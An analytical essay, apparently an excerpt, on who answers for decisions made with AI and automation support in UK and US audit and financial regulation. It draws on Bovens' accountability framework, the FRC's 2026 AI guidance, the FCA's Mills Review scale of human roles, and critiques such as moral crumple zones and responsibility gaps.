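# Human accountability for decisions supported by automation, and how reliance on automation changes risk

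## What it means to answer for a decision a machine helped to make

Decision support is software whose output informs a decision that a person formally makes. A bank's system scores a loan applicant and a credit officer decides; a hospital's system marks suspicious areas on a scan and a radiologist writes the report. If the decision is wrong, somebody has to explain it and somebody may have to pay for it. Regulators in finance and audit mostly hold that these duties stay with the person and the firm, whatever software they used. That position is harder to apply now that systems built on large language models do more of the work. It also depends on distinctions between accountability, liability, responsibility and control, which people use as near synonyms in everyday speech.

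### An actor and a forum

A usable definition of accountability comes from the study of government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional tribunal or a superior.

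Scholars disagree about whether accountability must include the threat of consequences, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens required at least the possibility of consequences, such as a fine or a ruined reputation, because without it the actor merely provides information. He avoided the word "sanction", which would have excluded ombudsmen, who in many countries obtain redress even though they cannot formally punish anyone.

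Transparency alone is not accountability. A complete log of what a firm's software did makes accountability easier, but nobody has answered for anything until a particular forum examines the log and can act on what it finds. People also use "accountable" to praise open and fair conduct. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, called this accountability as a virtue and distinguished it from accountability as a mechanism. The mechanism is the more useful sense for automated decisions because an outsider can establish whether it exists by looking for a forum, a duty to explain and a possible consequence. Software cannot be the actor in this mechanism because no tribunal can discipline it, even if it prints reasons beside each output.

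Actors give their account after the event, but Bovens noted that many of them expect a bad verdict and adjust their conduct beforehand. A regulator relies on this anticipation when it names an individual in the hope that this person will check the software more carefully.

In a large organisation it can be hard to identify the actor, because so many people handle a decision that an outsider cannot tell who contributed what. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. The forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member of the group, or each individual in proportion to his or her part. Bovens thought the last approach the most adequate morally, and he warned that pursuing the top person or the whole group often punishes people out of proportion to what they did. Those two approaches do spare the forum a long reconstruction of events. A rule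 that makes one named person answer for a decision or process, whether or not that person made or checked each decision, leans towards pursuing the person at the top.

### One audit, several people

Suppose an audit firm must establish that a client recorded its revenue correctly. Contract terms can affect when revenue counts, and the client has far more contracts than the audit team can easily read. The firm uses a tool that reads the contracts and separates ordinary ones from those that need closer work because of terms such as refunds or contingent payments. A junior auditor reviews the output, and a partner signs the audit opinion, the firm's public statement on whether the accounts give a true and fair view.

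The software company that sells the tool is the provider, and the audit firm that uses it in its own work is the deployer. The junior is the reviewer because he sees the output and can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. The partner is the accountable person. A central technical team at the firm writes the instructions that the tool follows, and the junior and the partner may never have met anyone on that team.

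Suppose the tool classifies a contract as ordinary even though the contract contains a refund clause. The junior accepts the classification, the partner signs, and the accounts overstate revenue.

The partner is accountable for the opinion because she has to explain it to the audit regulator. If the client sues, liability (the legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty) falls first on the firm, because the firm is the appointed auditor. Under UK company law, the partner's name and signature on the report do not by themselves make her liable in civil law, although she may be liable on other grounds. Accountability and liability can still overlap, since a fine from the regulator would be both a consequence of her accountability and a liability of her own.

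Moral responsibility depends on what each person knew and could have done. If the junior had time to open the contract and did not bother, he deserves much of the blame. If the firm gave him more contracts than he had time to check, more of the blame falls on whoever planned the work. The central team had more control over this error than the partner did, because it decided which clauses the tool would look for, yet the regulator may never call any of its members to account. Bovens treated accountability as one form of control among several, since orders, incentives and rules also direct conduct without obliging anyone to explain it.

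### Relying too much, and relying too little

Reliance is the degree to which people act on a system's output without independently checking it. No single level of reliance is right for every case. People over-rely when they accept output they should have checked, and under-rely when they discard or redo sound output. Under-reliance also does harm. For example, a junior auditor who rereads every contract because he distrusts a good tool uses up hours needed for riskier parts of the audit, and he may replace a correct classification with a wrong one.

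A firm's design choices partly determine how much its auditors rely on a tool. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, describes two hypothetical tools in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). One summarises a client's board minutes, and the auditor must still read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. The other scores contracts for risk and selects those the auditor will test. The auditor does not review each classification, but checks whether the overall result fits what he knows of the client and deals with the cases the tool flags as doubtful. The hypothetical firm justifies this lighter review on the grounds that it tested the tool beforehand. It doubts that current models would summarise minutes consistently well enough for auditors to skip reading them. The audit in the running example falls between the two,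 because the junior reviews the classifications but nothing ensures that he opens the contracts behind them.

Automation bias is the tendency to let automated output, or the lack of it, replace one's own search and judgement. It differs from reliance, which can be well judged. Experiments have produced two kinds of error from it. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when a junior employee accepts a tool's "fixed fee" label on a contract even though he has the bonus clause in front of him. An omission error is missing a problem that the system did not flag, as when the tool raises nothing about a contract and the employee never opens it. Omission errors are probably harder to reconstruct afterwards, because the file contains no specific bad advice that someone followed.

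Bias is one cause of weak review. In *The Mills Review*, a study of artificial intelligence in UK retail finance, Mills (2026) observed that oversight can also weaken when reviewers have too much to do or lack the right information. Employers set those conditions, so the cause of a weak review matters when assigning blame.

Algorithmic risk is the chance and size of harm from errors in an automated system or from misuse of its output. The two need different remedies, and the FRC treats them separately. Errors can come from a language model, which may invent a term, leave one out, distort its meaning or reason badly from it, or from the people who instruct the model, who may specify the task wrongly. Misuse can happen even when the output is good. In the FRC's example, a tool checks contracts for leases and summarises any lease sections it finds. An auditor mistakes this for a summary of the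 whole contract and so does not look for other obligations that the accounts should reflect.

The share of a system's outputs with errors that survive review depends on two quantities. The system error rate, *e*, is the share of outputs that are wrong before review, and the detection rate, *d*, is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. A better tool lowers *e*, while *d* depends on the reviewer's skill but also on the time and information available and how noticeable the errors are. The partner's signature changes neither quantity unless someone works differently because of it.

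Averages like these can hide how errors cluster. A common-cause error is one fault that produces many wrong decisions at once. If the central team's instructions leave out a type of refund clause, the tool may miss it in every contract on every audit that uses them. Juniors working unaided also miss clauses, but they are less likely to all miss the same type.

### Five roles for the person

The phrase "human in the loop" is the usual reassurance about automated decisions, but by itself it gives little idea of what the person does. The FRC defines it as a person who directs, authorises or reviews a system's actions or outputs while it runs, which covers both someone who plans every step and someone who clicks a button at the end.

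The Mills Review sets out a finer scale of five roles, ordered by how much the system does. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator of conduct in financial services, published the review in July 2026. Its board had asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to study how artificial intelligence could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. Mills took the scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which also specifies what the person can control in each role. The table combines the two accounts, with Mills's examples.

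| Role of the person | What the system does | What the person still does | Example in retail finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request | Plans the work, makes the decisions and calls on the tool when useful | Summarising the terms of a product |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts alongside the person | Edits the plan, divides up the tasks and can take over the system's share at any time | Comparing savings products with the customer's input |
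| Consultant | Leads the planning and the work | Gives preferences, expertise and feedback; can pause the work and request changes, but may have no means of taking over | Building a plan to switch providers |
| Approver | Prepares or starts actions | Authorises key steps and supplies what the system lacks, such as a password | Preparing an application or transfer |
| Observer | Acts continuously within preset limits | Monitors the results and can shut the system down | Executing approved actions and logging them |

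*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graduated scales of this kind to an older ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea equipment. The levels of driving automation are another example.

On this scale, "consultant" means the human, who advises while the system leads. On an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents alongside this one, it means the AI. In Mills's executive summary, the human in this role makes the decisions, but in his main text and diagram the human only gives guidance. The second version matches the original scale and is the better reading, since a person who still made the decisions would hardly have moved beyond the collaborator role. The difference matters a great deal for accountability, because a person who offered preferences rather than choosing between options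 can justify those preferences but not the choice.

The step from consultant to approver is also larger than it looks. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent writing a report. At the consultant level, the agent may ask the user to describe what the report should look like. At the approver level, it has already picked a format and asks only for confirmation. They list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of the approver role, and point out that if an agent needs only a simple approval to act, it is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

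The two accounts differ slightly on the observer's role. In Feng and colleagues' account, the user has activity logs and an emergency off-switch but cannot steer the system. Mills puts more weight on the limits people set beforehand, so the main human decision comes before the system starts.

Feng and colleagues also argue that a system's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability, since a very capable agent can still be required to consult its user before each action. If they are right, then somebody chose the reviewer's role, and a forum can ask that person to justify the choice. The scale already matters to regulators. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, by the lawyers Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026), reports that Mills found the regime for senior managers robust in the first three roles but under pressure in the last two, where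 managers may struggle to show that they took "reasonable steps". UK financial regulators use this standard to judge whether a senior manager did enough to prevent a breach.

The junior auditor looks like an approver, because the tool prepares the classification and he signs it off. If he reads each contract first and uses the tool as a second opinion, he is closer to an operator. Under the FRC's lighter design, he would be close to an observer for any contract the tool did not refer to him. The partner is further from the decision than any of these. She may see only the junior's conclusion, which would put her outside the loop by the FRC's definition, but she still answers for the opinion.

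### Four views and five questions

Regulators hold that the person and the firm stay responsible when a computer does part of the work, so the partner answers for the opinion however her team arrived at it. Critics reply that such a person is often accountable only in name, and takes the blame for errors she had no practical chance of catching. A third view is that responsibility lies with those who build and deploy the system, because they shape it and the conditions in which people use it. The delegation view is that the human or the machine, whichever performs better, should make the decision, and that people should supervise by checking the results.

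Five questions divide them:

1. Does accountability make people check the machine?
2. Can a reviewer who does check catch its errors?
3. Does greater reliance raise exposure to risk, or can it lower that exposure where the machine outperforms the person?
4. Who pays when a supported decision goes wrong?
5. What does a person need, beyond the authority to sign, to have real control over the outcome?

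## The regulators' view: the person and the firm stay responsible

British regulators of finance and audit have mostly declined to write separate duties for artificial intelligence. The FCA told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that its approach remains technology-neutral, according to *AI regulation in financial services*, a briefing by the law firm BCLP. Under this approach, a duty applies to an activity, such as lending or auditing, whatever tools the firm uses. A lender, for example, must work out whether a borrower can afford a loan, even if a spreadsheet or language model does the calculation instead of a clerk.

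### The case for leaving duties where they are

Rules written for a particular technology go out of date quickly. Mills noted that developers had released more than 20 frontier models since he began his review in late 2025. Technology-specific rules could also let a firm avoid an obligation by changing its software. Regulators therefore expect firms to apply existing rules. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, lists the main ones: the Consumer Duty, which obliges firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the rules on senior managers, outsourcing, operational resilience and model risk.

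The view also fits the way organisations have long worked. An audit partner gives contracts to juniors to read, the valuation of a pension scheme to an actuary and perhaps some routine checking to a contractor, and then signs the opinion herself. The FCA's conduct rules make this practice an explicit duty for senior managers in finance, who must take reasonable steps to delegate to an appropriate person and then oversee that person effectively. Managers still have to explain the work they delegate, and on this view the same applies when they delegate it to software.

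The firm should also be responsible because it decides whether to buy the tool, which tasks to give it and how many people to keep reviewing its output, and it benefits from any savings. A customer whose insurance claim the tool wrongly rejects had no say in these decisions. If a firm could answer complaints by blaming its software, it would have a reason to automate the decisions most likely to cause complaints. The customer could not sue the software either. Mills cites the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, for the point that AI systems have no legal personality. This argument is strongest between a firm and its customers, and it leaves open how the firm and the tool's provider should divide the cost.

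Regulators want a named person to be accountable as well as the firm. A firm's owners pay its fines, and managers rushing to adopt AI might come to treat those fines as a cost of growth. Mills argued that personal accountability could counter this. No firm told his review that the accountability model for senior managers should change, which is some evidence that firms accept the model, but not that it improves anyone's decisions.

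### Audit: the firm must justify how much it checks

On 30 March 2026, the FRC published guidance on generative AI and agentic AI, which pursues a goal over several steps with some autonomy. In the accompanying announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC called this the first such guidance from any audit regulator. It also stated that "the human auditor is always accountable" and explained that this followed from existing auditing standards, which the guidance did not change. Mark Babington, the FRC's executive director of regulatory standards, said that firms and their Responsible Individuals, the auditors whom a firm authorises to sign opinions, are accountable.

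Alongside the official PDF of the guidance, the FRC publishes a web version converted by an AI tool. It warns that no human has verified the conversion and that readers should not treat it as authoritative. An auditor cannot issue an opinion with such a warning.

The FRC wrote the guidance for the central technical teams that build AI tools and the methods for using them, rather than for the partner or the junior. According to the announcement, the person who signs is accountable, but most of the practical advice is for other people.

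The FRC divides the risks to audit quality into three types. Two of them, deficient output and misuse of good output, correspond to the two halves of algorithmic risk. The third is a non-compliant methodology, where the firm permits a procedure that fails auditing standards even when the tool works and everyone uses it as instructed. For example, an AI tool may read all of a client's contracts, where an auditor would have tested a sample, but may provide weaker evidence about each one. If the firm's methodology team overestimates what that evidence proves, every audit that follows the method will be weaker than it looks, even if its reviewers make no mistakes.

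Output can also be deficient because of errors that a reviewer of the final result would struggle to see. Some systems pass work through several components, and a small error in one can grow as others build on it. An agent that condenses its instructions to save space may gradually drift from its original goal. The auditor can introduce errors too, for example by uploading last year's memo when facts about the client have changed.

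For agentic tools, the FRC pays particular attention to control points, when a person reviews intermediate work, authorises an action or chooses what the tool should do next. The firm decides when these occur, for example before the tool takes a certain kind of action or after it has run for a certain time. The FRC treats control points as a safeguard, but it also lists people's decisions at these points among the causes of deficient output. An auditor who misunderstands the task, lacks technical knowledge or defers to the tool may tell it to continue when it should stop.

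Against deficient output the FRC sets four kinds of mitigation, and its contract-review example applies all of them:

- **System design.** The tool divides each contract into indexed passages. A language model extracts terms that may indicate risk and, in a separate step, evaluates the ones that need judgement. Another component calculates a risk score, and contracts above a threshold go to the auditor for testing.
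- **Certification.** Before release, the firm tests the tool on contracts from different sectors and with different wording. It includes deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether the tool refers them to a person.
- **Staff education and governance.** Auditors learn when the tool is suitable and what testing to perform on the contracts it selects. They must use instructions that specialists have already written and tested.
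- **Human review and oversight.** The auditor carries out only the lighter review, of the overall result and the doubtful cases.

A firm can do less testing, training or review if it does more of the others, so good test results and trained staff can justify lighter review. If auditors write their own instructions, central testing provides less assurance and review may have to be heavier. The FRC accepts that a firm may tolerate a higher risk of deficient output from a procedure if the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion would still be lower than with the alternatives. The regulator therefore does not require a person to check everything, but auditors must be able to justify how much checking they did.

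Suppose a client has 2,000 contracts, 100 of which carry a real risk of misstated revenue, and the tool selects 95 of those 100. The auditor can apply his skill directly to those 95. He never sees the other five individually, so he can catch them only if something in the selected contracts, or in his knowledge of the client, makes him suspicious. The FRC requires him to stay alert to such signs. But if a regulator later asks the partner why nobody opened one of those five contracts, she will have to rely mainly on tests that the central team ran months earlier.

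The American regulator has given less detail. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, published a staff paper on generative AI in July 2024. The paper reported conversations with audit firms and companies and set no new requirements. The audit firms said that people remained responsible for work they did with AI and that supervisors should review it to the same standard as other work. Under the board's existing supervision standard, the partner should match the extent of supervision to factors including the risk of misstatement and each team member's knowledge, skill and ability.

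"The same standard" sounds stricter than the British approach, which can allow less review when a tool has tested well. It also gives supervisors less guidance. A manager reviewing a junior's memo knows roughly which mistakes juniors make, but a language model's mistakes may be different and better written. The FRC asks firms to tell reviewers which faults testing has found in a particular tool and, in some cases, to have reviewers form their own view before comparing it with the tool's output.

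The FRC has drawn criticism from within the profession over how it deals with the risk that people will not review the output properly. Daniel Clark chairs the technology board of ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales. In ICAEW's article *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), he welcomed the guidance but objected that it confined automation bias to a single paragraph on page 35. The FRC actually raises automation bias on at least five pages, including in its discussions of control points and of review, but his complaint is still fair. On most of those pages the FRC mentions the bias as something auditors should be aware of, and it leaves "strategies for avoiding it" to each firm's training, without describing any. It gives far more detail on how to choose and configure a model.

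Clark also worried about what happens to professional judgement in the long term. The FRC acknowledges that human expertise may erode, but classes this as an organisational risk and sets it aside to concentrate on the quality of individual audits. That limit is reasonable for a technical document, but it leaves a gap in the wider case, because accountability through human review will always need people who can do the work well enough to judge it.

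### Finance: a named manager and "reasonable steps"

UK financial regulation goes further than audit in tying duties to particular people. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a firm allocates responsibility for each key area of its business to a senior manager, whose appointment the FCA has to approve. A Statement of Responsibilities records what that person answers for, so when something goes wrong in lending, the regulator can look up who was responsible for lending. This directly addresses the problem of many hands, because it settles who is responsible before anything fails.

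To hold a senior manager liable for a firm's breach under the Financial Services and Markets Act, the regulator has to establish that the firm committed the breach, that the manager was responsible for the activity in which it occurred, and that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it. Legislation passed in 2013 would have required senior managers in banks to prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament reversed this in 2016, so the burden of proof is on the regulator. The FCA considers what a competent manager would have done at the time, in that role and in those circumstances.

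Suppose a lender uses a tool that reads bank statements and estimates income. In March the provider updates the underlying model, and the tool begins to overstate the income of self-employed applicants. Until somebody notices in June, the lender grants loans that people cannot afford. The firm has probably broken its duty to check affordability. Whether the manager has failed too depends on what she arranged and what she knew. She might show that the firm tested the tool on self-employed applicants, required notice of updates, retested after each one and tracked missed payments by type of customer. If so, and if the error was too small to detect before June, the regulator would struggle to prove a case against her. The case would be much easier to prove if complaints reached her in April and she let the tool run.

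A system's complexity is unlikely to excuse the senior manager responsible for it. CMS's *FCA Mills Review*, a law firm's summary of the FCA's position, reports that complexity is not a valid defence for failures. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) records the objection that it is unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand, and the FCA's answer that it is reasonable to expect a senior manager to understand them. That answer is convincing if understanding means knowing what the system does, where it tends to fail and who is watching it, but much less so if it means being able to explain why a language model produced a particular sentence, which its own developers often cannot do.

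Firms have asked where the line is between those two demands. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. The FCA has preferred examples to new rules, and FOW (2026), a trade news service, reported in June that the FCA would publish cases of good and poor practice later in the year. Until then, a manager who does not know what will count as reasonable may avoid a useful tool, or may commission a lot of paperwork in the hope that some of it will count.

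Mills examined how the regime would fare as systems take on more of the work. His text describes the last two of the five human roles, approver and observer, as an emerging pressure point, but his table applies that term only to the observer. According to the table, accountability remains clear when the person is an approver, though oversight becomes more challenging. When the person is an observer, the firm is likely to find it difficult to show meaningful human control. Mills was concerned that the regulator might be unable to identify who was in fact responsible for an outcome, or might identify a person who could not have exercised control.

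His confidence in the regime at the earlier stages depends on the table's assumption that the human still decides at the consultant stage. If the human only gives guidance at that stage, as in the original scale, the strain could begin one stage earlier than in the table.

Mills presents opaque systems mainly as a problem for managers, who may find it harder to show that they took reasonable steps. But the burden of proof formally falls on the regulator, and opacity can make its case harder to prove too. Poor records of what a system did may make the firm look bad in an investigation, but they also deprive the investigator of evidence. This is a reason to require firms to keep those records, and Mills does recommend stronger expectations that firms provide evidence of outcomes and control.

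Many firms told Mills that they expect to remain responsible for outcomes but have limited visibility into the models they buy, or control over them. He did not conclude that responsibility should move. He thought that future models might make this easier by being less opaque, and that better assurance tools, used before and after release, may help managers detect problems in third-party models. He also recommended that the FCA track how far firms move towards the approver and observer roles, clarify what reasonable steps mean in those roles, and use the evidence to decide whether the rules need changing. His position is more provisional than saying that existing rules are enough, and is close to that of Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England. According to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, she wants regulators to keep asking whether technology-agnostic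 frameworks remain sufficient.

The regime is also changing for reasons unrelated to AI. In *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, the UK government aims to halve the regime's regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability strong. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) introduced a first set of changes from 24 April 2026, mostly to reduce unnecessary burdens such as repeated criminal records checks. A second phase, which depends on legislation, may change the senior manager roles themselves while firms are still working out what the people in those roles must do about AI.

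### American brokers and lawyers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates brokerage firms in the United States, requires each firm to run a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the rules. In June 2024 it reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. If a firm uses AI in its supervisory system, for example to screen brokers' emails for misconduct, its procedures should address the model's accuracy and reliability.

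Here the duty to supervise is an obligation in its own right, which a firm can breach by running a poor system. Federal securities law also allows the Securities and Exchange Commission to penalise someone who fails to reasonably supervise "another person" who commits a violation. That wording fits software awkwardly, because if a chatbot misleads a customer and no employee did anything wrong, there is no other person whose violation the supervisor failed to prevent. Regulators would probably have to rely on the firm's own duties instead.

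The duty is more personal for lawyers. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, require lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that nonlawyer assistants act compatibly with the lawyer's professional obligations. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the association's ethics committee applied these supervision rules to generative AI. It allowed the amount of checking to vary with the tool and the task, much as the FRC does. But a lawyer who files a brief also owes the court a duty of candour, so she must correct the filing if it cites invented cases, even if her firm tested the research tool thoroughly.

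### Is a tool like a junior employee?

All these arrangements are adapted from the supervision of people, so it matters how closely a tool resembles a junior employee. Junior employees differ from tools in at least three ways: a supervisor can question them, they learn from correction, and they have something to lose.

A partner who doubts a junior's conclusion can ask which parts of the contract he read, and he may admit that he skipped the annex. She can also ask a language model for its reasons, and the FRC suggests that tools explain their outputs and cite the passages they used. Citations let the reviewer check those passages. A fluent explanation is weaker evidence because, as the FRC warns, these tools can sound confident when they are wrong. Citations also cover only what the tool found, so they can't direct the reviewer to a refund clause that it missed.

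Correcting an audit tool also differs from correcting a junior. A junior who is told once that he overlooked a refund clause will probably look for one next time, including on other clients. The tool may repeat the error until somebody changes its instructions, but the correction then reaches every team at once. The provider can also change the model even if the auditors have corrected nothing, and a tool that handled refund clauses in the spring may handle them worse in the autumn.

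A junior who signs off work he never did may lose his job or his chance of qualifying, while a tool faces no such sanctions. This difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because fear of sanctions can also lead a junior to hide a mistake, and conscientious people check their work for other reasons.

The regulators have a good reply, though one has to infer it from what they require of firms. The senior's duty concerned her own conduct: whom she chose, what she told him, how closely she watched him and what she did when the work looked wrong. It never depended on the junior being afraid, and she can do the same things with a tool. Auditors and bankers already rely on spreadsheets and valuation models that cannot be questioned or frightened, and they are still considered responsible for the figures. The people who select, instruct and use the tool can still face consequences.

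A firm can also test a tool more thoroughly than it can assess a junior employee through an interview and a probation period. It can run the tool on a thousand contracts with known answers before the first audit and again after every update, and it can withdraw the tool from all its teams in an afternoon. The FRC's certification process is in effect a substitute for what a partner used to learn about someone by working beside them.

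The FRC acknowledges that audit firms usually cannot obtain a model's training data and may be unable to inspect the logic of components they buy. It does not forbid such components, but says that a firm may need to test more to compensate. A firm can responsibly use such a component if it can judge the results, but tests cover only the kinds of case that somebody thought to include.

The reply also depends on the firm having the resources to do all this. Ian Pay, who leads on data analytics and technology at the accountants' institute ICAEW, said that smaller audit firms do not have the specialist teams the FRC describes and rely heavily on outside providers for both technology and methodology. Clark said that most AI tools now used in audit are features that vendors have added to existing products, and that the FRC offers few ideas about what to ask those vendors. A sole practitioner who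 gets the tool, the method and the test results from one supplier is as accountable for the opinion as a partner in a large firm, but she will have little evidence of her own to offer if the regulator asks why she relied on the tool.

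## The critics' view: the human is accountable only on paper

Critics of the regulators' view think much human oversight of machines resembles the extreme case of a sole practitioner who has to answer for a supplier's tool that she cannot test herself. Four of their arguments, set out below, share the claim that putting a person's name on a decision can hide who controlled it. Each concerns a fault in a different part of the arrangement, so an audit firm could answer one and still be exposed to the others.

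### Blame lands on the nearest person

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argued that the operator of an automated system can instead protect the technology, by absorbing the blame for a failure.

She starts from the fact that designers, managers and maintenance staff share control of a complex system with its operator. The automation handles ordinary conditions, so the operator takes over mainly when something has already gone wrong, often with poor information and skills that have faded from lack of use. Afterwards people want an explanation, and the operator's last actions are the easiest to see. They call the cause "human error", usually meaning the operator's error, not the designer's, so the operator gets a larger share of the blame than he had of the control.

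Formal rules can produce this result too. Under the American certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If a confused handover causes a crash, the autopilot has not failed by that standard, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

Something similar could happen in the audit if the tool classifies the contract with the refund clause as ordinary but shows a middling confidence score beside it. The firm can then claim that the tool worked as designed and that the junior should have followed up. On Elish's argument, the weak part of the arrangement is the inquiry after the failure, if it examines only the people named in the audit file and not the central technical team or the provider.

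Elish did not think this happens in every case, and her counterexample is a good basis for objecting to the argument. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. Press reports blamed the computer, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. She pointed out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already assigned the fault, and that the technicians had almost no way to know the machine had malfunctioned.

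Her explanation gives no clear prediction about whether the junior would be blamed for an audit failure. Such failures usually come to light slowly, so investigators have time to look beyond him. But he could have opened the contract, which makes him easier to blame than a technician whose screen showed the wrong information.

The argument also concerns public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and Elish sets legal liability aside. A regulator can reply that a forum with time and expertise assigns blame better than the press does. Her two main cases partly support this reply. French investigators of the 2009 Air France crash listed the aircraft's feedback to the pilots among the causes, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots. But the presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident found systemic problems and still wrote that the accident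 would have been minor if not for human failures.

### Reviewers cannot do what the policies require

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, of which 23 were proposed or enacted laws. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State lets its agencies use facial recognition in some high-impact decisions if these are subject to "meaningful human review". Green's argument against such policies has four steps:

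1. The policies allow governments to use algorithms in serious decisions on condition that a person oversees each decision.
2. This condition protects the public only if the overseers can reliably recognise bad output and correct it.
3. Most of the research suggests that they cannot.
4. The condition still reassures legislators and the public, so agencies can adopt flawed algorithms without having to defend them on their merits.

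Green concludes that the policies give a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies pass accountability down to junior staff. On this argument, a weak safeguard can be worse than none because it removes the pressure to fix or abandon the system.

Evidence bears most directly on the third step. Even if reviewers usually perform badly, the reason matters. Green told the Financial Times that people who oversee automated decisions, such as those to ban Gmail accounts, have tight schedules and many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). An employer could change both conditions. If they explain most of the missed errors, "cannot" is too strong, and the conclusion should be that reviewers need more time. Green could reply that a policy that merely requires a human reviewer gives agencies no reason to pay for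 that time.

The fourth step is harder to establish, because a survey of policy documents can show that legislators made oversight a condition of using algorithms, but not how many agencies would have rejected a bad system if requiring oversight had not been an option.

Green wrote about government but noted that much of his analysis applies elsewhere. In the audit, it applies to the junior's review. The firm cannot justify releasing a mediocre tool on the grounds that a person looks at every classification if that person misses most of the errors.

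The FRC's lighter design partly avoids this objection, since it does not assume that an auditor will catch each mistake. It also resembles Green's own proposal, which would require an agency to justify its algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then obtain public approval before using it. The FRC's certification process includes some of the same steps inside a private firm, but not public approval. In the FRC's contract example, the firm tests the tool on difficult contracts, whereas Green would want it to test the reviewers as well. The firm could do this by planting wrong classifications in the tool's output and counting how many the juniors find.

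### Perhaps nobody is responsible

Elish assumed that somebody other than the operator had a fair share of the control. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a more radical possibility, which he called the responsibility gap. On the usual view, people are responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have known enough about what would happen. A machine that learns from data may behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could predict. The machine cannot be responsible either, so for some harms it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

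Matthias's gap differs from the ordinary difficulty of finding the right person. As Elish recounts, Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems in 1996: the number of people involved, bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without being liable for it. Better records and stricter law could lower all of these. Matthias's gap would remain even with perfect records, because nobody could have foreseen the result.

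Whether the audit contains such a gap depends on why the tool missed the refund clause. If the central team left refund clauses out of its instructions, there is no gap, because somebody made an avoidable mistake. A gap is more plausible if the instructions were sound, the tool passed its tests, and the language model then misread a kind of clause it had previously read correctly.

The firm can still be held accountable for choosing to use the tool, because the team knew it would make some errors, even if nobody could predict that particular one. Similarly, a hospital can answer for adopting a screening test with a known rate of missed cancers without knowing in advance which patients the test will fail. A gap in accountability remains for kinds of error that competent testing would not have led anyone to expect. That gap may be small for a tool that reads contracts and larger for an agent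 that plans its own work.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a fuller reply in 2018, prompted largely by the debate over autonomous weapons. They argued that people can have meaningful control over a system without approving each of its actions, provided it meets two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The tracing condition requires its actions to be traceable to at least one person, involved in its design or use, who understood what it could do and accepted that they could be held responsible for the effects.

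Auditors want to see contracts whose terms affect when revenue is recognized. A tool that classifies contracts for them might instead respond to phrases that usually accompany such terms, and fail when a client's lawyers write in a different style. To check whether the tool tracks the terms themselves, an audit firm can add a refund clause in unfamiliar words to an ordinary contract and see whether the classification changes.

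Tracing leads to a less comfortable result for the regulators, because the partner who signs may not understand what the tool can do. The head of the central team may well understand it, in which case the firm has meaningful control over the tool, and the fault lies in the choice of accountable person. The firm could correct this by making the head of the central team answerable too, or by giving the partner enough information to judge the tool herself.

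The hard part of this reply is deciding how much understanding is enough, since almost anybody can have a general idea of a tool's purpose and almost nobody can explain each output. In the opinion piece *The three-year test*, Shabad (2026), a former security executive, argues that people can answer only for decisions they authored, and that a senior leader should be able to defend a significant decision three years later without documents. That is too strict, because audit partners answered for their juniors' reading of contracts, which they had not done themselves, even before the juniors had software. His main example also weakens his dismissal of audit trails. The Danish regulator found that Danske Bank's board could not answer its questions because the bank had documented its decisions poorly, so better records would have helped.

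The computer scientist Lumbroso (2026) proposes a more workable standard in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*. Because a person can approve or reject an output without understanding it, he argues that whoever makes an important choice should record what would have changed it, in a form that a third party can test. A partner has nothing to check if a junior writes "reviewed, no issues", but if he writes that he accepted the classification because clause 14 allows refunds only before delivery, she can read clause 14. Lumbroso's supporting cases come mostly from his own projects, and he does not claim that they prove the method works better.

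### The law treats a deferential decision as a human one

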